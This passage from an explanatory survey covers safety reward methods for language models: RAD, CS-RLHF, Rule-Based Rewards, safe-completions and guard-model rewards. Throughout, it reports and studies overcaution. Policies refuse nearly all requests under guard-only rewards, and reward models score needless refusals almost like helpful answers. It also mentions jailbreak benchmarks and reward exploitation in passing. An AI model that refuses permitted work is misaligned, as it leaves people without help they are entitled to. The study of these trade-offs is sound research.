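*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), ranks the starting model's and the trained policy's responses separately from lowest to highest cost, then compares the costs at each rank. Ideally, the trained policy's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

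Instead of requiring this condition directly, RAD calculates how far the cost has fallen at each rank, counts any increase as zero, and requires the average to be at least κ, which the researchers set to 10. A Lagrange multiplier again enforces this minimum.

This rule still allows compensation. Suppose all ten of the starting model's responses have a cost of 2, while the trained policy has nine with a cost of −12 and one with a cost of 20. The cost falls by 14 at nine ranks, so the average improvement is 12.6 and the policy passes, even though its worst response is much worse. The researchers' guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if the cost does not rise at any rank. They say such increases typically approach zero near the end of training.

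Developers can also give some ranks more weight than others. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the responses with the highest costs, up to a chosen share of the total. If CVaR counted only the worst tenth in the example, the improvement would be zero and the policy would fail.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared the policies with Safe RLHF under an equivalent limit. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last column shows GPT-4o-mini's judgments of harmlessness on HarmBench, a collection of hostile prompts.

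| Method or weighting | Safe responses, by cost model | Wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Worst costs only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| Power | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Wang | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Equal at all ranks | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| One chosen rank | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |

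The exponential, power, Wang and linear weightings all give more weight to higher costs. The RAD paper describes the method's share of safe responses as consistently higher than the baselines', but two of the seven versions fell below Safe RLHF. Equal weighting brought no clear benefit, probably because it amounts to a limit on the average cost once the cost has fallen at every rank.

Concentrating on the worst costs worked better, but the CVaR policy had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's policy and won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. RAD's cost model also learned only from comparisons, so its safety percentages, like HC-RLHF's, depend on an arbitrary zero. On HarmBench, which avoids that problem, the versions that weight high costs more heavily mostly did better, but by small margins.

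### A retrained cost model

RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD all rely on the cost model to detect harm. Pandit and colleagues, who criticised Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting to alarming words, replace it with their own classifier in Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF).

The classifier was trained on just 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs. The data included ordinary safe responses, harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, and safe responses containing sensitive terms, such as a lesson on ethical hacking. The last group teaches the classifier not to label a response harmful just because it contains a sensitive term.

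To compare the scorers, Pandit and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 test prompts with both policies. Human experts then checked the responses that each scorer had marked safe.

| Policy that wrote the responses | Scorer | Marked safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's cost model | 94 | 86 |
| | CS-RLHF's classifier | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF's cost model | 230 | 217 |
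| | CS-RLHF's classifier | 898 | 842 |

When either scorer marked a response safe, it was correct more than 90% of the time, but the two differed in how many of the safe responses they identified. At least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses were safe, so the older model identified at most 12% of the safe ones. In training, a scorer like this would penalise most acceptable answers.

Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Scores are higher when a scorer identifies both proper refusals of harmful requests and proper answers to harmless ones. Their classifier scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's responses and 0.96 on CS-RLHF's, close to the 0.89 and 0.92 from human verdicts. The older cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

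These results show that the older model marked far too many responses unsafe in this setting, but not that keywords were the reason. A model that ranked responses perfectly but had too strict a threshold would also mark nearly everything unsafe. In Peng and colleagues' results, the Safe RLHF cost model marked 90.6% of Beaver-v1's responses safe, compared with 9.4% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses here. The prompts were different, and the model versions or score scaling may have been too. Pandit and colleagues' hand-picked examples, such as the lock-picking answer, are better evidence of sensitivity to words.

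Pandit and colleagues also object to training on comparisons on theoretical grounds. Five responses to a prompt can form ten pairs but have only five safety labels, and ten responses can form 45 pairs but have only ten. They argue that the comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so it has two label terms for each comparison term, however many pairs there are. Safe RLHF's cost model can still misjudge safe responses, but the number of pairs does not explain why.

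### The case for a fixed penalty

CS-RLHF also drops the adjustable multiplier. Training maximises

average helpfulness − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

with a constant λ, where d is now the highest average cost allowed. Unlike RePO, this formula takes the average before it removes negative values, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. Suppose that the limit is 0.2 and that nine responses have a harm probability of 0.05 while a tenth has 0.95. The average is 0.14, and the penalty is zero.

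Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps any excess over the limit small. The policy that maximizes their objective must score at least as high on it as the best policy that meets the limit, which incurs no penalty. If the maximizing policy exceeds the limit, its gain in helpfulness over that policy must therefore be at least as large as its penalty. The gain cannot be larger than the range of helpfulness scores, so if scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 30, the average cost can exceed the limit by at most 1/30, or about 0.03.

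This result applies only to the best possible policy, which PPO may not find, and only to the classifier's average score. λ also still needs tuning. Pandit and colleagues chose it by trying several values and weighing safety against helpfulness.

CS-RLHF's fixed penalty works differently from the one used by Dai and colleagues, which may explain why their seven fixed weights all did worse than an adjustable one. Dai and colleagues subtracted weight × cost from the reward of every response throughout training. With a weight of 10, a policy gained 10 points by lowering the cost of an already safe response from −2 to −3, so it had a strong incentive to refuse. CS-RLHF's penalty applies in full while the average is above the limit and disappears once the average is below it. It therefore behaves somewhat like a multiplier that switches between zero and λ, and even a large λ gives the policy no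 reason to become safer than the limit requires.

The weights also multiply scores on different scales. In the RePO tests, Safe RLHF lowered Alpaca-7B's average cost by almost 19 points, so a weight of 5 would have changed the average reward by about 94 points. The CS-RLHF classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so even a weight of 30 can change the reward by at most 30 points. A weight that was far too strong for Dai and colleagues is therefore little help in choosing one for the classifier.

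The evaluations also differed. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each fixed-weight policy with the untrained Alpaca-7B. Pandit and colleagues had people compare CS-RLHF with finished Safe RLHF and SACPO models on 1,172 prompts. The table counts ties as half a win.

| CS-RLHF compared with | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
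| P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO | 57% | 51% |

On 120 new jailbreak prompts the gap was much wider, with 106 safe responses from CS-RLHF and 22 from Safe RLHF. But the classifier that labeled these responses had also supplied the harm score in CS-RLHF's training, so the human comparisons are more reliable evidence.

The human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF overall, but the researchers had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so either change could explain the result. They also compared fixed and adjustable weights separately, but the fixed weight was much larger, so that test does not show which change mattered. With the same classifier and limit, a large enough fixed penalty and an adjustable multiplier should in theory produce similar policies, because both are designed to find the most helpful policy within that limit. The fixed penalty would then make training simpler or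 more stable, but would not make the model safer.

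## Scoring responses against written safety rules (2023–2026)

The cost models in Safe RLHF and its successors learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples. When developers change their definition of harm, they have to collect new labels and retrain the model. They can avoid much of this work by writing the definition as rules and prompting a language model, called a grader, to judge each response against them.

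OpenAI has used this approach since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The GPT-4 technical report describes graders called rule-based reward models, in which GPT-4 itself classified each response under a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content. The policy then received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

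Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a later version that gives the grader many small questions instead of one large one. They wanted more control than human feedback had given them. In one experiment, annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means relabelling the human data, whereas a rule can be rewritten.

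### From yes-or-no questions to a reward

Rule-Based Rewards begins with a policy document that assigns each kind of request a type of response.

| Response type | Example requests | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Advice on committing crimes, hateful content | A brief apology and a statement of inability to help, with nothing added |
| Soft refusal | Requests for methods of self-harm | An empathetic apology and gentle encouragement to seek help, without the methods |
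| Comply | Ordinary requests, and borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text | A full answer |

Mu and colleagues then wrote 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. One is that the response contains a short apology, another that it criticises the user's request, and another that it contains disallowed content. They had noticed that language models judge narrow points like these more accurately than they rate a response under a long policy.

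The grader answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature that the reward can use. Sparrow's rule model also used the probability of "Yes", but DeepMind had to train it on human ratings, whereas the OpenAI grader needs only a prompt with instructions and a few examples. Mu and colleagues used a grader trained only to be helpful because it labelled disallowed content with higher precision.

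Five more features give the probabilities that a response belongs to each of five classes, ranging from "ideal" to "disallowed". The method multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions for each class, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × feature₁ + … + w_N × feature_N

with 18 to 23 features, depending on the response type. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons that included no unsafe requests.

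To choose the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses of known quality to each training prompt. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (judgmental or illogical, for instance) and an answer with the disallowed content. The rules already determine how these responses should rank, so nobody has to compare them by hand. For each pair, the loss is

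max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives the harmful answer a score of 3 and the ideal refusal a score of 1. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. It reaches zero once the rule features give the refusal an advantage of at least 3 points over the harmful answer, and a larger advantage doesn't reduce it further. The weights therefore adapt to the scale of the helpfulness score. Developers who use a fixed penalty have to adjust for that scale by trial and error. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type gave a low error rate.

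The fitted weights rank responses correctly only when the responses resemble the synthetic ones, and a policy in training may write something different. The method also needs the correct response type for each prompt. Mu and colleagues assigned the types automatically, and human labellers agreed with 85% of the "comply" assignments, 90% of the hard refusals and 96% of the soft refusals. A wrong assignment has the same effect as a wrong tag in Llama 2.

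### How accurate the graders were

The researchers marked by hand which propositions were true of each of 518 responses and used these labels to refine the grader's prompts. They tested graders of four sizes, the largest comparable in size to GPT-4. The last three columns show the share of comparisons in which the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Average accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, requests to answer | Ranking errors, soft refusals | Ranking errors, hard refusals |
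|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.78% | 32.67% | 23.23% | 5.18% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.05% | 17.33% | 3.54% | 0.85% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.84% | 5.43% | 1.01% | 0.57% |
| Large | 100% | 93.63% | 1.52% | 0.51% | 0.28% |

The smallest grader answered yes-or-no questions less accurately than chance, yet the reward built on it seldom ranked an ideal hard refusal too low. This can happen because the weights apply to the grader's probabilities, which can differ between good and bad responses even when the final yes or no is wrong. The same reward made far more mistakes on soft refusals and on requests that the policy should have answered, and the latter had the highest error rate at every grader size. When Mu and colleagues used larger graders in training, the policy's safety stayed about constant and it refused fewer safe requests.

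The large grader was 96.87% accurate at identifying disallowed content but only 82.90% accurate at judging whether a response fully complied with the request. Its accuracy on new responses may be somewhat lower, because the researchers adjusted the prompts using the same labels they used to measure accuracy.

### Comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues trained three policies with PPO. The first used only helpfulness data. The second also used human safety data, for which experienced annotators followed detailed instructions to rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third used Rule-Based Rewards. Members of the research team judged responses without knowing which model produced them. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, which is low if either one is low. The final column comes from a separate automated test on 790 unsafe prompts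 from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training signal | Responses free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 | Responses free of disallowed content, unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

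The 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model is small given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. But F1 probably understates the benefit of the rules, because the first measure is a share of all responses, and about 80% of the prompts in the human evaluation were safe ones that rarely lead to a harmful answer even from an unsafe model. On the unsafe WildChat prompts, the helpfulness-only model produced disallowed content 31% of the time and the rule-trained model 4%. The grader that scored this test had also supplied the training reward. When scored by Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier from Meta, the gap was smaller but the three models ranked in the same order.

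Human feedback produced the safest policy in all these tests, and Rule-Based Rewards scored higher on F1 only because the rule-trained policy answered more safe requests. F1 weights harmful answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who thinks one harmful answer is much worse than one needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human-feedback model, even though it refused more safe requests, such as a question about how to steal a base in baseball.

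The annotators' instructions help explain this caution. Mu and colleagues' first policy trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the evaluation. The annotators had collected varied responses, but only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers obtained the model in the table only after adding about 50 different stock refusals as bad examples. With Rule-Based Rewards, the grader penalises a needless refusal directly whenever the policy produces one.

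### Correcting overcautious and permissive reward models

Mu and colleagues also added the rule features to other reward models, using a medium-sized policy. The headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped in their table of raw results. The printed headings would make the human-feedback policy unsafe and very willing to answer, the opposite of the main result, so the figures below assume the headings were swapped.

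| Reward | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness model + rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Human-feedback model | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human-feedback model + rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Model with outdated safety data | 80.1% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Model with outdated safety data + rules | 90.8% | 97.9% | 75.2% |

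Adding the rules to the overcautious human-feedback model raised the share of safe requests answered by 16 points and lowered safety by 3 points. Adding them to the model with outdated data raised safety by 11 points without increasing refusals. In their discussion, Mu and colleagues describe this second model as overcautious too, which fits the printed headings but not the corrected ones. Under the corrected headings, it was permissive, and the rules moved the two policies in opposite directions. This is expected, because the fitting procedure sets the weights to correct the existing reward model's ranking errors.

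The researchers tried removing parts of the method:

- They replaced the fitted weights with hand-set ones, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content. The policy was slightly safer (96.2%) but answered fewer safe requests (90.3%). Multiplying these weights by ten moved it further the same way, to 98.6% and 87.7%.
- They left out the supervised fine-tuning on ideal synthetic responses that normally precedes PPO. Safety rose to 95.8%, and safe requests answered fell to 88.8%.
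- They kept that fine-tuning but left out the rule reward. Safety was 89.2%, about halfway between the helpfulness-only policy and the full method.
- They used the rules alone on safety-related prompts, without the helpfulness score. Over-refusal rose slightly.

The mixture of prompts also affected the results, as it had for Anthropic's assistant and for Sparrow. A larger share of prompts that called for refusal made the policy safer but also more likely to refuse safe requests. To test how much the rules reduced the need for human labels, the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the number they had labelled for the grader. The resulting policy answered only 71.5% of safe requests.

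Mu and colleagues caution that the method suits behaviour that developers can break into clear, easily judged statements. Such rules would be harder to write for the quality of an essay. They also warn that replacing human judgement with a language model's may amplify that model's biases.

### Safe-completions: multiplying safety by helpfulness

Under the hard-refusal rules, a bare refusal ranks above a response that declines and then offers other useful information, and a safe partial answer can't be the ideal response. The method can therefore balance answering against refusing across many prompts, but on any one prompt it favours one or the other.

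*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can fail. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse unsafe requests, two prompts seeking the same technical details about igniting pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that was more openly suspicious. The model had learned to judge the apparent intent of a request, although the danger lay in the content of the answer. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which may serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, in subjects such as biology and computer security.

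Yuan and colleagues' alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each response for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety score

The safety score is 1 if the response complies with the written policy for that category of harm, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor violation. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting useful alternatives. Both scoring models receive the prompt and the final response, but not the reasoning of the model being trained.

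OpenAI also changed the rules that the safety score enforces. The old policy on illegal activity disallowed requests that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user clearly states a wish to do harm, the model should still decline to give even general information.

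The table extends the earlier example of multiplication with a refusal that offers alternatives and has an invented helpfulness of 0.3. In the last column, the harm scorer wrongly gives the partial answer a safety score of 0.40.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety score | Reward | Reward with the partial answer misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
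| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With correct scores, the partial answer ranks first, and there is no penalty weight to choose. After the scoring error, it still ranks above both the bare refusal and the harmful answer, which no fixed weight could achieve, but falls narrowly below the refusal with alternatives. The error therefore changes which response ranks first, but the user still gets some help and no dangerous content. The partial answer keeps its lead as long as its safety score is above 0.49.

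The product also tolerates some underestimation of harm. If the harmful answer's safety score rose to 0.20, Llama 2's switch would give it a reward of 1.0, whereas the product would give it 0.20. Under the product, the harmful answer would need a safety score above 0.54 to beat a correctly scored partial answer. This design needs to give credit for alternatives, because the harmful answer (0.10) beats a bare refusal (0). If the helpfulness model gave every refusal a score of zero, the policy would have a small incentive to answer requests it should decline.

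Another weakness is that the reward can't fall below zero, however dangerous the response. Suppose the starting model gives each of the original three answers a third of the time and the KL strength β is 0.2, as in the earlier calculation. The optimal policy under the product gives the partial answer 85% of the time, the harmful answer 9% and the refusal 6%. With subtraction and a weight of 2, the harmful answer's share was only 0.2%. Lowering β to 0.05 reduces the share under the product to about 0.02%. The product removes the penalty weight, but developers still have to set the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty.

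### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe-completions, with a recipe similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. Both models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same remaining training data. The researchers tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each, and used a reasoning model to grade the responses.

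The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones overall. Among responses graded safe, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on a 1-to-4 scale for malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. Training had rewarded the safe-completion model for offering such advice and alternatives.

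In the human evaluation, three to five reviewers compared the two models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity. They applied their own idea of safety instead of that scale, and they did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

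The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed helpfulness and safety together. These results are stronger evidence that the added material was useful to people than the automated grades are.

Safe-completions did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, according to the automated grader. Some loss is expected, because a model that tries to give a useful answer has more chances to reveal too much than one that declines in a sentence. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe. They had a reasoning model rate the harmfulness of each unsafe response by its potential severity and likelihood, without reference to OpenAI's policy. For benign, dual-use and malicious prompts alike, the safe-completion model's unsafe responses were less often rated moderate or high in harmfulness and more often low or negligible.

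Serious failures seem to have become less common. That shift alone doesn't show this, because the serious share would also fall if a model made just as many serious mistakes and many more trivial ones. But the researchers found a similar shift when they counted harmfulness as a share of all responses, and human reviewers rated 33% fewer of the safe-completion model's responses clearly unsafe.

The researchers also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of which looked dangerous but were harmless. The two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model's safe responses scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

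This experiment compares two complete methods of safety training. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, which taught it to choose between a full answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives. The results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying the scores works better than subtracting a penalty.

### o3 and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement.

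The differences were larger than in the controlled pair. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and GPT-5 Thinking won 56% of the helpfulness comparisons to o3's 32%. GPT-5 Thinking also scored higher on safety with the automated grader, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Of its unsafe responses to the biology prompts, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may learn safe-completions especially well. A stronger model might also have improved this much under refusal training, but the comparison didn't include a version of GPT-5 with refusal training to test that.

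### Why adding logarithms has the same effect

Developers can express the same "both must be good" rule as a sum, by taking logarithms first:

ln(helpfulness × safety score) = ln(helpfulness) + ln(safety score)

The sum of the logarithms ranks responses in the same order as the product. In an ordinary sum, a high helpfulness score can make up for a very low safety score. This is much harder with logarithms, because the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, while a score near 1 adds almost nothing.

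The two versions affect training differently, even though they rank responses identically. With a KL penalty, the logarithmic version favours the policy

new probability ∝ starting probability × (helpfulness × safety score)^(1 ÷ β)

In the three-answer example with β = 0.2, the harmful answer's share is now about 0.02%, compared with 9% for the plain product. The drop in reward from 0.54 to 0.10 is 0.44 as a product but 1.7 in logarithms.

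Multiplication also requires scores with a meaningful zero, and scores learned from comparisons don't have one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a different group from ArmoRM's developers, solve this with a reference response. For each quality they calculate

transformed score = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Any constant added to both scores cancels out. If people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, adding the two transformed scores gives the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on both.

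Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses, shown here with helpfulness and harmlessness as the qualities.

| Response | Probability of beating the reference on helpfulness | Probability of beating the reference on harmlessness | Sum of ordinary scores | Probability of beating it on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

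The two responses' ordinary scores, measured from the reference, are equal. With β at 1, the transformed reward makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. The transformation also reduces the incentive to improve responses that are already good. Raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely under the ordinary score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. The reward model probably can't make such a fine distinction reliably, so reducing the reward for it leaves the policy less to exploit.

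Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The transformed reward did better than the best of nine weightings of the ordinary sum at every distance from the starting model that they tested. They scored the results with a larger reward model that they had not used in training. When they trained for harmlessness alone, the transformation also reduced how often the policy told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, a pattern that Bai and colleagues had seen in Anthropic's early policies.

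The evaluation somewhat favoured the method, because it counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's typical response on both qualities. The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Lowering the reference for a quality makes its score level off sooner, which shifts training towards the other quality much as changing a weight would, so the method replaces one setting with another.

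Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who had objected that a dangerous response can tie with an acceptable one, borrowed their solution from economics. Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good brings less satisfaction than the one before. The researchers applied this idea to the harmlessness score r and left helpfulness unchanged:

transformed score = ln(r + 1), if r is above 0

transformed score = 2r, if r is 0 or lower

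Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another scores 0.5 for each. Both sums are 1. After the transformation, the totals are −2 and 0.9, so the second, acceptable response ranks higher. This rule is weaker than multiplication because a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh any harm.

The researchers trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2B on the transformed rewards and compared it with the same model trained on the ordinary sum. An AI judge found the transformed version more harmless in about 34% of comparisons and less harmless in 11%, and the rest were ties. Leaving out ties gives the 75% win rate that the researchers report. The two models were nearly equal on helpfulness, where the transformed version had a win rate of 52%.

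Small changes to the formula had large effects. When the researchers kept the logarithm but stopped doubling negative scores, the policy became evasive and won only 7% of the untied comparisons on helpfulness. In another experiment, they transformed the helpfulness score instead. Raising the multiplier for low scores from 1 to 3 increased the harmlessness win rate from 28% to 86% and reduced the helpfulness win rate from 61% to 29%. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared their method only with an equally weighted sum, so better weights might have achieved the same gain.

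### Safe-completions in OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card states that all GPT-5 models use safe-completions. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's overall safety approach as similar to that of earlier models in the series.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), for the company's new flagship model, has a section called "Safe Completions". Its main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. In the card for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI called the corresponding measure "not_unsafe" and defined it by the model's output. A bare refusal would count as a safe completion under the new definition, so the rate doesn't measure helpfulness, although its name suggests that it does. Readers also can't tell from the rate whether OpenAI still multiplies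 two scores in training.

OpenAI measures over-refusal separately and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones. It also applies this approach to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and evaluates what they do as well as what they write.

Refusal training continues alongside safe-completions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, in tests designed to trick the models into giving disallowed help with cyberattacks. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

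## Guard models as rewards for reasoning models (2025–2026)

Guard models, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, are harm classifiers designed to filter prompts and responses. In 2025 and 2026 several developers used them to score harm during training, so they did not have to write rules for a grader. Many of the policies they trained were reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before the final answer. Harmful text can appear in the reasoning, the answer or both, so the developers also had to decide which part to score.

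### How the Qwen team trained its guard model

Alibaba's Qwen team describes its guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The version used for training other models is a language model fine-tuned from Qwen3. It writes a short verdict that gives a safety label and a category of harm and, for responses, states whether the response is a refusal.

The training set has 1.19 million samples, about 41% prompts and 59% responses. Some are human-annotated and others are synthetic. The team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not react to single words. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful text, so the team used base models, which have no safety training, to generate unsafe responses. It also collected chains of thought from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1.

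Several Qwen models labelled the data and voted on each sample. On a small set that people had also labelled, the votes scored above 0.9 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on a company's policy. Few samples had this label at first, so the team created more:

1. It split the data into two halves.
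2. On the first half it trained strict and permissive models, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe samples.
3. It applied these models to the second half and labelled a sample controversial where their verdicts conflicted.
4. It swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

The report is inconsistent about which ratio makes a model strict, but the procedure only requires models that differ in how readily they label a sample unsafe. "Controversial" therefore marks samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, rather than a middle level of severity like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Finally, a larger Qwen model helped correct labelling errors.

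The four-billion-parameter version, which the team later used as a reward, had an F1 score of 84.0 on human-labelled output from reasoning models when controversial text counted as unsafe. WildGuard scored 71.4.

### Two rewards from the same guard

The Qwen team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either reason first ("thinking mode") or answer directly, with two different rewards. The first uses only the guard's safety label:

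reward = 1, if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe"

reward = 0, in all other cases

The second, called the hybrid reward, adds the guard's refusal label and a helpfulness score from a separate reward model:

reward = −10, or the helpfulness score if that is lower, when the reasoning or the answer is unsafe

reward = −5, or the helpfulness score if that is lower, when the answer is a refusal

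reward = helpfulness score, in all other cases

A controversial response gets no reward under the first formula. The report does not define whether it counts as unsafe under the second.

For the training prompts, the team took harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that includes disguised attacks. It sampled eight responses to each and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. The reason lies in the update algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* also uses. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt:

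advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more probable. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

An invented group of four responses shows how the hybrid reward works.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
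| Harmful answer | 4 | −10 | −1.44 |
| Refusal | 0 | −5 | −0.41 |
| Safe answer | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Better safe answer | 2 | 2 | 1.03 |

The harmful answer is the most helpful, but the cap removes that benefit. The refusal becomes less likely here because the group also contains safe answers. In a group with only refusals and harmful answers, the refusals would have the higher reward and become more likely. The large penalties also shrink the gap between the two safe answers' advantages to only 0.20. If those two answers were the whole group, their advantages would be −1 and 1, so helpfulness has more influence once harmful answers and refusals are rare.

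The cap cannot correct the guard's mistakes. If the guard labels a safe partial answer unsafe, the answer gets −10 and ranks below a refusal.

To avoid testing the policy with the model used to train it, the team measured safety with WildGuard and with Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted to act as a judge. WildGuard also identified refusals. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests.

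| Mode | Reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refused | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | None (original model) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| | Guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| | Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking | None (original model) | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| | Guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| | Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

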